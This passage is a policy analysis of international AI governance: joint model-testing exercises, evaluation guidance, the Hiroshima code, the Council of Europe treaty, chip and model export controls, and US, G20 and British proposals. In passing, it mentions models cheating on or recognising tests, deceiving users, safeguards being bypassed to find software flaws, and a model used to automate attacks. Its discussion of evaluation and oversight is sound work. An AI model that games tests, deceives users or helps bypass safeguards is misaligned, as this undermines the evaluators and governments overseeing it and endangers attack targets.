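| Languages and hacking, February 2025 | Input and analysis on hacking | Singapore, Japan, Britain, Australia |
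| Agents, July 2025 | None | Singapore, Britain, France, South Korea, Australia, EU |

The United States still influenced the third exercise indirectly, since the testers used an American government version of one of the hacking benchmarks.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined each member's part in the three exercises and found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of them. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent tests, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the members best placed to notice the errors had little control over the graders. The study doesn't establish whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles or lacked the means to do more. Either way, a member that has not run such tests will find it hard to judge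 whether to trust another member's results.

The network has published no further joint exercise, according to Adan and colleagues, whose search ran to October 2026. Singapore and South Korea have continued joint testing as a pair. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes their tests of whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as registering a new employee.

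### The best-practice document

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the centre's aim in the network as technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

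The members published a short list of agreed points early in 2026 and completed the network's *Best Practice* in July. It is guidance for independent evaluators who use existing benchmarks and mark the answers automatically. In outline, it recommends that they:

1. Decide why they are testing the model, and define the ability they want to measure.
2. Choose a benchmark that measures that ability, is neither too easy nor too hard, and is unlikely to have been in the model's training data.
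3. Divide the questions into separate groups. As a starting point, a handful are for exploration, 70 to 80 percent are for refining the instructions and settings, and the rest are only for the final score.
4. Begin with a small run to catch faults, then put each question to the model several times and report the uncertainty.
5. Compare a sample of the automated marks with human ones.
6. Keep full records, including the model's version and settings, and read them for signs that the model cheated or recognised the test.

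The third step prevents the common error of refining the instructions on the same questions that produce the final score, which is like rehearsing a class with the real exam paper. Several other steps address problems from the joint exercises, such as the different settings that made the three maths scores differ and the graders that missed harmful answers.

The document leaves out much of what a safety standard would need. It does not cover tests of safeguards, propensity tests (which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), or studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful. It refers evaluators elsewhere for most problems specific to testing agents, and it gives no guidance on interpreting results. An evaluator could follow every step to measure a model's knowledge of virology and still not learn whether the model's safeguards hold, whether the model would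 deceive its users, or whether its score is too high for release.

The three joint exercises progressed from basic abilities to safeguards and then to agents, but the guidance mainly covers the kind of test the members ran in the first. There is a case for starting there, since medicines regulators also began with a subject on which they already largely agreed, stability testing, and the members could not have written sound guidance on agents while still learning how to test them. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

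The United States influenced the text more than its record in the joint tests would suggest. The document builds most directly on a draft NIST guide, and NIST says the earlier list of agreed points reflects many of its centre's efforts. A large member can apparently skip joint tests and still do much to set the agreed method.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023 and published a code of conduct that October. The code lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as managing risks before and after release, reporting incidents and sharing information. It is voluntary, and much of it is vague. For example, the first action is to take "appropriate measures" to identify and reduce risks, but the code doesn't specify a test or what result would be unacceptable.

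Companies report on what they do through an OECD questionnaire based on the 11 actions, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD tested a draft with 20 organisations from ten countries between July and September 2024, launched the framework in February 2025, and publishes the reports online. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that pledged to take part in the first round, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, which also notes that the OECD does not endorse or certify the companies it lists.

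The first round produced 25 reports. The total was still 25 on 4 May 2026, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Later that month the OECD launched a shorter version of the reporting framework, meant particularly to attract small and medium-sized companies (OECD, 2026). The OECD's next analysis will draw on reports received by 1 September 2026.

More reports from small companies would make the Hiroshima framework more representative but would do little for frontier safety, because few organisations can train a frontier model and several of them pledged to report at the start. The framework's main weakness is that readers have to rely on each company's own account, because nobody inspects the company or tests its models to confirm its answers. It lacks even the written questions that governments ask about one another's nuclear safety reports before they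 meet.

Supporters can point out that the reports are public and follow a common format, so a customer or regulator can compare two companies' answers. A company that has publicly described a safeguard will also find it harder to drop quietly. That gives the promise some value, though the value depends on outsiders noticing when a company breaks it.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only one of the three texts designed to be legally binding. It is meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a goal that overlaps only partly with frontier safety. The treaty is better suited to a case where a government agency uses a biased system to refuse benefits than to one where a model could help someone make a weapon.

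Governments began signing the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, and the Council of Europe says the others include all the G7 members. But the treaty binds only signatories that ratify it, and by then only the European Union had done so, on 15 May 2026. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needed four more ratifications, including at least three from members.

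Even in force, the treaty would leave governments much choice in how they handle private companies. It covers public authorities and private companies that act on their behalf. For other companies, each government can either apply the treaty's obligations to them or address the risks by other means. Ukraine, for example, declared that it would take "other appropriate measures", according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Private companies build about nine in ten notable AI models, so this option covers most of the industry.

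The convention also has broad exemptions. It doesn't apply to national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore often not cover a developer's work on a frontier model before release, which is when pre-deployment evaluation takes place.

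These choices resemble those behind the Convention on Nuclear Safety, where negotiators kept the obligations general to attract reluctant countries. The flexibility on private companies probably made it easier for the United States to sign. It also means two countries could ratify the treaty and still treat the same developer quite differently.

### Whether the texts can keep up

The network's technical staff worked quickly, completing three joint exercises in about eight months. Writing an agreed text took much longer.

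| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Hiroshima code to the launch of company reporting | 15 months |
| Founding of the network to its first best-practice document | 20 months |
| Opening of the Council of Europe convention to its first ratification | 20 months |

AI changed considerably over the same periods. A week after governments began signing the convention, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The network was using school maths problems in November 2024, but by July 2025 it was testing agents because companies were starting to deploy them. A year later, its written guidance still deferred most questions about agents.

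Formal standards bodies are slower than the clubs, but they have finished more. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. It writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and both the United States and China take part. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and independent auditors can certify a company against them. The Hiroshima code came out two months earlier and offers no certification. However, a company could manage its AI systems as the ISO/IEC standard requires and still release a dangerous model.

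The network's guidance tells evaluators how to choose a benchmark without prescribing one, so it won't become obsolete when models master today's benchmarks. But two evaluators can follow it faithfully, choose different benchmarks and reach different conclusions about the same model. The shipping safety treaty offers a possible solution, because its amendments take effect on a set date unless enough states object. None of the AI texts has a similar way to update a list of required tests.

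### How the texts compare with a working standard

The four tests of a shared standard apply to each text as it stood in 2026.

| | Best-practice document | Hiroshima code | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rule specific? | On how to run a test, but not on which test or what result matters | Rarely | No, mostly principles |
| Do members put it into practice? | Nothing obliges them to | 25 organisations had reported by May | Not in force in June |
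| Does someone check? | No | No, companies describe themselves | Governments will report to one another once it is in force |
| Does it reach important outsiders? | Anyone can use it, but nothing pushes them to | It reaches leading American developers, but not through any penalty | Countries outside Europe can join, but those that stay out lose little |

The network's best-practice document comes closest to a technical standard, and a law could make its method compulsory. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and a regulator could use the document to judge whether evaluations meet that requirement.

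The joint exercises have also begun the work needed for mutual recognition. The three teams that compared their code in 2024 learned about one another's methods, much as the FDA did by watching European inspectorates. But the models that members named in the first two exercises were already public, and the network's published guidance doesn't commit any member to accept another's results. None of the three texts specifies a test result that would require a developer to delay or restrict a model's release.

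## What could an AI club offer its members and deny to outsiders?

The AI texts that groups of states have produced so far withhold almost nothing from countries that stay out. A club with a more demanding safety standard would probably need to offer something in return. It could plausibly offer advanced chips, access to frontier models, access to markets, and information about tests and threats. The United States already restricts chips and has briefly restricted models, but countries could not gain access to either by adopting a safety standard.

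### Advanced chips

Developers train frontier models on specialised chips that few companies can make. American firms such as Nvidia design most of the leading ones, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and its factories depend on Dutch and Japanese equipment. The American, Taiwanese, Dutch and Japanese governments can each block a sale by refusing an export licence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that a coalition of democracies use this control as leverage.

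A company that can't import chips can still rent computing power from a data centre abroad. Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips this way, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). To restrict this, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

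The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips, unnamed sources told The Business Times. But a developer that releases half as often can still release a dangerous model. Restrictions also give China more reason to make its own chips, and Chinese companies are catching up, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI.

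The November rule depends on who uses the chips, so a Chinese developer can't escape it by testing its models more carefully, and a careless developer in an allied country keeps its supply. In December 2025 Washington also let outsiders buy some of the benefit by authorising exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* interprets this as a strategy of keeping a lead at the frontier while earning money from sales of less advanced chips. A safety club would need a more predictable policy, because a state has little reason to accept a burdensome rule to get chips it might be able to buy anyway.

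### Pax Silica

In the same month, the United States launched Pax Silica, its own group on the AI supply chain, with seven members: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They cooperate on minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and data centres. Ten more partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, as Tanner and colleagues report. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. By August there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

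The Carnegie Endowment notes that some commentators have called Pax Silica a club whose insiders could control bottlenecks in chip production. The members do hold several of those bottlenecks. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, they also promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. But the declaration doesn't define a trusted partner or specify what a member must do to remain one. CEPA, a Washington think tank, criticises the group for unclear entry criteria and vague commitments.

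The Pax Silica declaration sets no safety requirements for models. It contains one general line about trustworthy systems being essential to security and prosperity, and nothing on testing, safeguards or release. The EU has a binding AI law, but the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) explains the EU's signature in terms of supply chains and competitiveness. At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI. It commits them to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

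On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration. They were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the declaration as a political commitment that creates no new legal obligations.

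The group on technology security comes closest to addressing safety. Signatories agreed to protect sensitive technology, including software and know-how, from illicit transfer and unauthorised access. This could help prevent the theft of a dangerous model, but a member could meet the commitment and still let a developer release a model untested.

The most concrete verification system under Pax Silica would cover cargo. The US State Department has proposed a platform that would verify shipments of chips and minerals and speed qualifying ones through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. The department offered up to $50 million for the project, but Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had received an award.

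Pax Silica could still become more useful for safety. Its members already meet, and they control things that other countries want, so adding a testing requirement might be easier than founding a new club. But many of them have just signed a statement favouring light regulation, and the requirement would change the terms on which they joined.

### Eighteen days without two models

A company that runs a closed model can refuse users access, and its home government can order it to. The United States showed this in June 2026 with two models from Anthropic, an American developer. In April, Anthropic had given a small group of organisations access to Mythos so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, it offered the EU access. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use.

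On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, and by the next day it had switched off both models for everyone.

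At a dinner on 15 June, just before the G7 summit in Évian, France, representatives of several G7 members asked US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about a "trusted partners" scheme. It would let allied countries or individual companies use the most advanced American models. The representatives argued that better models would strengthen their defences against cyberattacks from rivals such as China. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes the talks as exploratory and reports no agreement.

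On 26 June, Washington then let only certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Anthropic said these were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July, and Anthropic was working with the government to extend Mythos to partners abroad, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

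The legal basis for the order is doubtful. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export unless technology or source code was transferred. When the department issued the order, Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. If courts reject this kind of control, a club could not rely on it to exclude outsiders.

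### What allies learned

The *Pax Silica Declaration* lists frontier models among the technologies on which members should work together, but signing it did not protect Britain, Japan and the other founding partners, which lost access along with everyone else. Although a weakness in the models' safeguards prompted the order, it restricted access by nationality, so no government could have regained access by passing a stricter testing law. Access to models is therefore an excludable benefit, but the United States has not used it to reward safety.

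In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's executive vice president for technology sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, counts some 135 publicly funded projects in 46 countries to build AI under national control. Many of these began before June, so the cutoff strengthened an existing trend. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a national frontier model.

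Other governments may turn to open-weight models, which no supplier can switch off. RUSI points to Singapore's national AI programme, which builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Open-weight models are also the main way around any attempt to exclude outsiders. Some now score close to the leading models on tests of hacking ability, although closed models still do better at the hardest tasks. Outsiders can also gain access to closed models. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets.

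Chatham House expects allies to keep competing for access to American models despite the cutoff, since cyber defenders everywhere can use such models. But allies now have to allow for the chance of losing that access.

The joining inequality can show how much this matters. The numbers here are invented for illustration. As in the earlier example, following the club's safety rule costs a state 10 and brings it a direct benefit of 2. Suppose that the best models are worth 12 to the state, and that open-weight models, which outsiders can also use, are worth *a*. A member expects to keep its access with probability *q*, and falls back on open-weight models if it doesn't. Joining pays when:

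2 + *q*(12 − *a*) > 10

| Value of open-weight models (*a*) | Extra value of the best models (12 − *a*) | How likely continued access must be (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | More than 67% |
| 2 | 10 | More than 80% |
| 3 | 9 | More than 89% |
| 4 or more | 8 or less | Joining never pays |

As open-weight models improve, the supplier's promise has to become more reliable, and eventually no promise is enough. A supplier could make its promise more reliable (raise *q*) by guaranteeing notice before any cutoff, or by agreeing that only a breach of the safety rule would justify one, but the United States has done neither.

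A club is easier to start with model access than with a tariff. A tariff puts little pressure on outsiders until enough states have joined, but a single supplier can offer its models to the first member on the same terms as the tenth. However, a club that relies on one supplier would probably end if that supplier left.

### Certifying countries and closing markets

More states could help enforce a rule based on market access, because every country has a market. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the most detailed scheme of this kind, which has five steps.

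1. Countries with leading AI industries set up regulators at home and help other countries do the same.
2. A group of states founds an International AI Organization, which writes minimum standards together with national regulators.
3. The organisation certifies countries instead of companies. It checks whether a country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
4. Participating countries ban imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export chips and models to those countries.
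5. In a stricter version, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law to qualify for certification.

The standards could require a country to license the development and release of models trained with more than a set amount of computing, the companies that train them, and large data centres. These data centres would not be allowed to serve unlicensed developers. The proposal gives example thresholds of 10²⁴ calculations for training and 1,000 advanced chips for data centres. Under the proposal, regulators would revise the training threshold as training becomes more efficient.

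The scheme resembles the FAA's assessments of foreign aviation regulators. National regulators would still supervise their own companies, so an American developer would not have to show its trade secrets to inspectors from rival states. A country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies instead. Governments often lack the will to impose sanctions. The fifth step is meant to solve this, because once the restrictions are in law, a government has to make an effort to avoid enforcing them. Trager and colleagues admit that if a major market left, others might follow until the stricter agreement collapsed.

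The scheme's proponents want it to cover the world eventually but suggest a smaller group might have to start it. They expect a club of aligned states to form faster and share sensitive information more readily, but they also expect less legitimacy and weaker compliance elsewhere.

Trade law probably leaves room for the import ban. WTO treaties let a country restrict trade to protect life, health or its essential security, as long as it doesn't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety to disguise protectionism. WTO judges may weigh how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative was reasonably available. The ban would have a better chance of being upheld than Nordhaus's uniform tariff because it would apply only to products connected with the danger.

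The legal argument is weaker for a small club. Trager and colleagues rely partly on the ban following an internationally agreed standard, and a rule written by a few like-minded states might not count as one. A careful developer in an uncertified country could also argue that importing countries should test its model directly, which would restrict trade less than excluding its whole country.

Open-weight models create a bigger problem, because they never pass through customs. A ban could deter banks, hospitals and other regulated companies from using them, but not criminals. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

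The ban would also require importers to know which AI was used to make a product. Suppose a certified country imports a car part from another certified country, and the manufacturer designed the part with software that relied on a model trained in an uncertified country. A port inspector can see whether a tanker has a double hull, but no inspection of the part would reveal that the model was used to design it.

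The timber trade has a partial solution. Certified and uncertified wood can look identical, so auditors follow certified wood through every company that handles it. Trager and colleagues point out that similar records are possible for digital goods. But AI use would be harder to record, because employees at any supplier might consult a model several times a day, while a log passes through a limited number of sawmills and traders. A club could more realistically apply the ban only to AI services and to products that run a model when customers use them. This would leave out goods merely designed with AI, but regulators might be able to enforce it.

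### The pull of the European market

The EU already makes companies follow AI rules to sell in its market, without a club. Its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, is the standard example of the Brussels Effect. Apple, Google and Microsoft changed their policies to keep access to European customers. Trager and colleagues cite effects on company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries.

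The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office request information about general-purpose models, demand access to them and evaluate them, with independent experts' help if necessary. Access to the European market is therefore the benefit with the clearest existing link to a safety rule. Part of the effect should also spread automatically, because a company that tests a model before selling it in Europe will often sell the same model elsewhere. Safeguards and incident reports spread less easily, because a company can provide them in one country and omit them in another.

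The EU's influence depends on companies wanting to sell there. A developer could launch late in Europe, offer a weaker model or stay away. Political pressure can also soften the rules before they spread. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, although its transparency rules took effect on 2 August. The EU can set conditions for a model that a company offers to Europeans, but in the June cutoff it had no power to obtain one that the US government had told the company to withhold.

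### Shared tests and early warnings

Developers and a few government institutes have most of the detailed information about how frontier models fail. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days' access before release. A classified process determines which models this covers, and no other country has a right to take part. The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity weaknesses.

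Governments can easily exclude outsiders from this information by keeping it confidential. But outsiders soon benefit from it anyway. If a member warns a software company about a flaw, the company's update protects customers everywhere.

Exclusion can also make members less safe. An outsider that isn't told about a dangerous flaw may not fix it, and attackers can then use its computers against other countries. Chatham House argues that denying models to foreign AI safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. A sensible club would therefore send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve benefits such as full test results, testing tools and early access to models for members.

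Members would still worry about exposing secrets, because even a safety standard can reveal how a developer built its model or how someone might misuse it. The International Atomic Energy Agency faced a similar problem when governments began giving it intelligence about suspected nuclear sites. It restricted the material to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and punished leaks. Trager and colleagues think such measures would help with AI but expect states to keep some information to themselves.

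A club could share detailed incident reports only with governments that require their own developers to report incidents in the same form. This would tie a benefit to a safety rule without a tariff or an export ban. G7 leaders discussed sharing incidents at Évian, but the network of government AI institutes has no such condition. The exchange would appeal most to states with frontier developers or skilled testers. A government with neither would have little to contribute and might struggle to use what it received, so it would probably need training as well as data for membership to be worth much.

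## Would the United States accept a club's rules, and could others start without it?

Any exchange of incident reports would depend heavily on the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters. The US government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements with those companies to rules shared with other countries. In September 2026 it pressed other governments not to create new bodies to oversee AI, although some of its decisions since then point the other way.

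### What Washington has put in writing

President Donald Trump set out the American approach in an executive order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The scheme has four steps.

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
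2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

A developer can decline to take part, and no benchmark result blocks a release. The order also states that nothing in the scheme authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models, though Congress could still create one.

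Other governments would struggle to build a shared standard on this order. They can't copy its secret threshold, and its benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might fall outside them. Tanner and colleagues add that the order gives no purpose for the 30 days of access beyond identifying which models it covers, and that it is unclear whether this access will connect to the pre-release evaluations that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs.

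Even a voluntary scheme met resistance inside the administration. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, and the final order cut the review period from a proposed 90 days to 30. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, also criticized the order, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

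The United States took a similar position abroad as the G20's host for 2026. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that, before the group's ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a White House official said Washington would press members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI development. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) notes that Washington was objecting to bodies that could write rules and did not propose any rules of its own. Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to public trust and safety.

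G20 ministers agreed on two texts on 2 September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that all 20 countries had accepted the main statement, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Both texts recommend that each government write its own policies and protect its "national sovereignty" when regulating new technologies. The second, G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), also recommends applying existing laws first, writing new rules only to fill gaps, and considering what people lose when a rule delays a technology.

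In their main statement, the G20 ministers affirm that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Relying on consumer choice is reasonable for ordinary quality, but it doesn't work for dangers that cross borders, because a victim such as a hospital hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack did not choose the attacker's model.

Both texts are still compatible with a club. The Carolina Principles support international standards from standards organisations, along with voluntary cooperation between governments. The main statement encourages members to advance the science of measuring AI and recognises that AI tools could help countries compare safety data and avoid duplicate tests. The sovereignty clause also protects governments that want strict rules, since the European Union can cite it to defend its own AI law. Washington has therefore accepted language that could cover shared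 testing methods, but it opposes any new body to enforce them.

### Signs of movement

In September the administration also asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release. It had reversed that request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented.

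The reversal matters because the institute is probably Britain's most valuable contribution to a club. In July, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argued that the institute gives Britain international standing "that capital cannot buy". But the institute can test an unreleased American model only if the developer supplies it, and the September request showed that Washington can interfere with this. A club would need a firmer commitment from Washington, because the same administration has already changed its decision once.

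Two days before the Telegraph report, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This is a bigger change than the reversal because it replaces a request with a requirement, at least formally. Incident reporting is also one of the easiest subjects on which to write a shared rule. The United States and its allies could use the same definition of an incident, deadline and form without giving any foreign body power over an American company.

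Trump's own language has changed less clearly. In September he called warnings of an existential threat from AI a "HOAX", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same month, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails while the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI. By the end of November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was borrowing Trump's word "guardrails" to describe what AI companies lacked. Using the same word makes it easier to begin negotiating, but it doesn't show that the two leaders want the same rule.

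Officials in Washington also disagree about who should lead. Curi describes a contest between the Commerce Department, which controls chip exports and the testing centre, and the White House's science and technology office. A White House spokesperson dismissed Curi's report as "fake news". As of September, the administration was still debating a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, opposed creating any new AI regulator. Such a body would give other countries' regulators an American counterpart to work with.

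Congress may push further. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. They can hold hearings and pass bills, but overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each house. Congress could also weaken existing rules. The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, and that a bipartisan draft from June would create a federal framework while temporarily overriding some state AI laws. A club could write requirements compatible with the state laws without Washington's signature, but that approach would fail if Congress replaced those laws with looser ones.

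The evidence suggests that the United States might accept common incident reports and test methods, particularly if its officials helped write them. It would be much less likely to accept an international body that could delay an American release. Tanner and colleagues report that leaders at the G7 summit in June supported moving from isolated national rules towards a harmonised framework for protecting children online. The administration therefore does not oppose harmonisation in every field. The summit's texts did not mention the G7's own Hiroshima process.

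### Britain's Manchester Compact

Burnham wants to test how far Washington will go. Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026, and he hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. His priorities changed quickly. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that neither Burnham nor his team saw AI as a priority in itself.

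Burnham explained the change to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, in a session transcribed in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The AI Security Institute had written to warn him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute stressed how uncertain this was. He also told the committee that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Many earlier clubs also began after a shock, but AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale of the Amoco Cadiz oil spill or Chernobyl.

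The compact would be based on four guardrails, which *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes in broad terms. The second and third columns of the table are an assessment based on that description and on American policy so far.

| Guardrail | What a checkable rule would have to add | Likely American response |
|---|---|---|
| People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in | A test of control, and a result that stops development | Resistance to any compulsory halt |
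| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Which incidents, to whom and by when | Most favourable, since it already demands some reports |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Who the experts are and what they can see | Easier if companies agree voluntarily |
| AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Which users to refuse and which safeguards to use | Easy agreement in principle, harder on open-weight models |

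Burnham told the committee that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. That would let them see more than a developer chooses to publish, which no existing AI text from a group of states can guarantee. But Liam Byrne, a Labour MP questioning him, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. A rule that gives experts access must therefore also specify what they can publish, or at least what they can tell a government.

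The timetable is short. Burnham's office has promised that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. Britain would then have less than a year before it hosts the leaders' summit in November 2027. The international network of testing institutes took 20 months to produce its first guidance, and it did not need China's agreement. In a year, Britain could plausibly get governments to adopt a principle, an incident form and some existing guidance on testing. A new standard for deciding when a model is safe to release would almost certainly take longer.

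Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico analysis, compares the plan to Gordon Brown's use of the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. According to this account, Britain must first win consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI, which would mean overcoming American reservations, Chinese ambitions and divisions within the British government. Unlike Burnham, Brown had an existing body, the Basel Committee, to write the detailed rules.

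Britain has also chosen to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids a domestic law that might later clash with the compact, but it gives up the method that worked for tankers, where the large markets legislated first. Developers would have less reason to fear failed talks if Britain had no rule ready to enforce. However, the British market is much smaller than the American or European market, so a British law alone might not have much effect.

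### A consensus that includes both rivals

Stanciuc reports that Burnham calls Britain an "honest broker" because it has ties with the United States, the EU and China. But a text acceptable to every G20 member may commit them to very little. Stan points out that the G20 cannot compel anyone, though national governments often cite its language when they act at home.

*The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2025) examined nine years of G20 documents and found that the group's approach to AI stayed cooperative through changes of presidency and tension between members. This shows that rivals can keep signing AI texts together, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept a rule that an inspector could check. The September statement asks each country to make its own policy.

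A G20 presidency can also proceed without full agreement. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, but the other leaders adopted a declaration that covered responsible AI governance, according to SAIIA's *The UK Should Be the G20’s Bridge Builder*. In September 2026, China accepted only part of a statement by G20 finance ministers, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). Britain could likewise invite willing members to adopt a more demanding annex while everyone else signs a general text. As a club agreement, the annex would need to offer a benefit that only its members receive.

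The United States might oppose such a group, as it threatened supporters of the charge on shipping emissions. To avoid a similar dispute, the club could leave membership open to the United States from the start and write rules that treat American companies no worse than those of its members.

### What the others could bring

The countries most likely to start a club without the United States are often called middle powers, a group that usually includes Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the larger EU states. They have four main assets, but none gives them control over frontier models.

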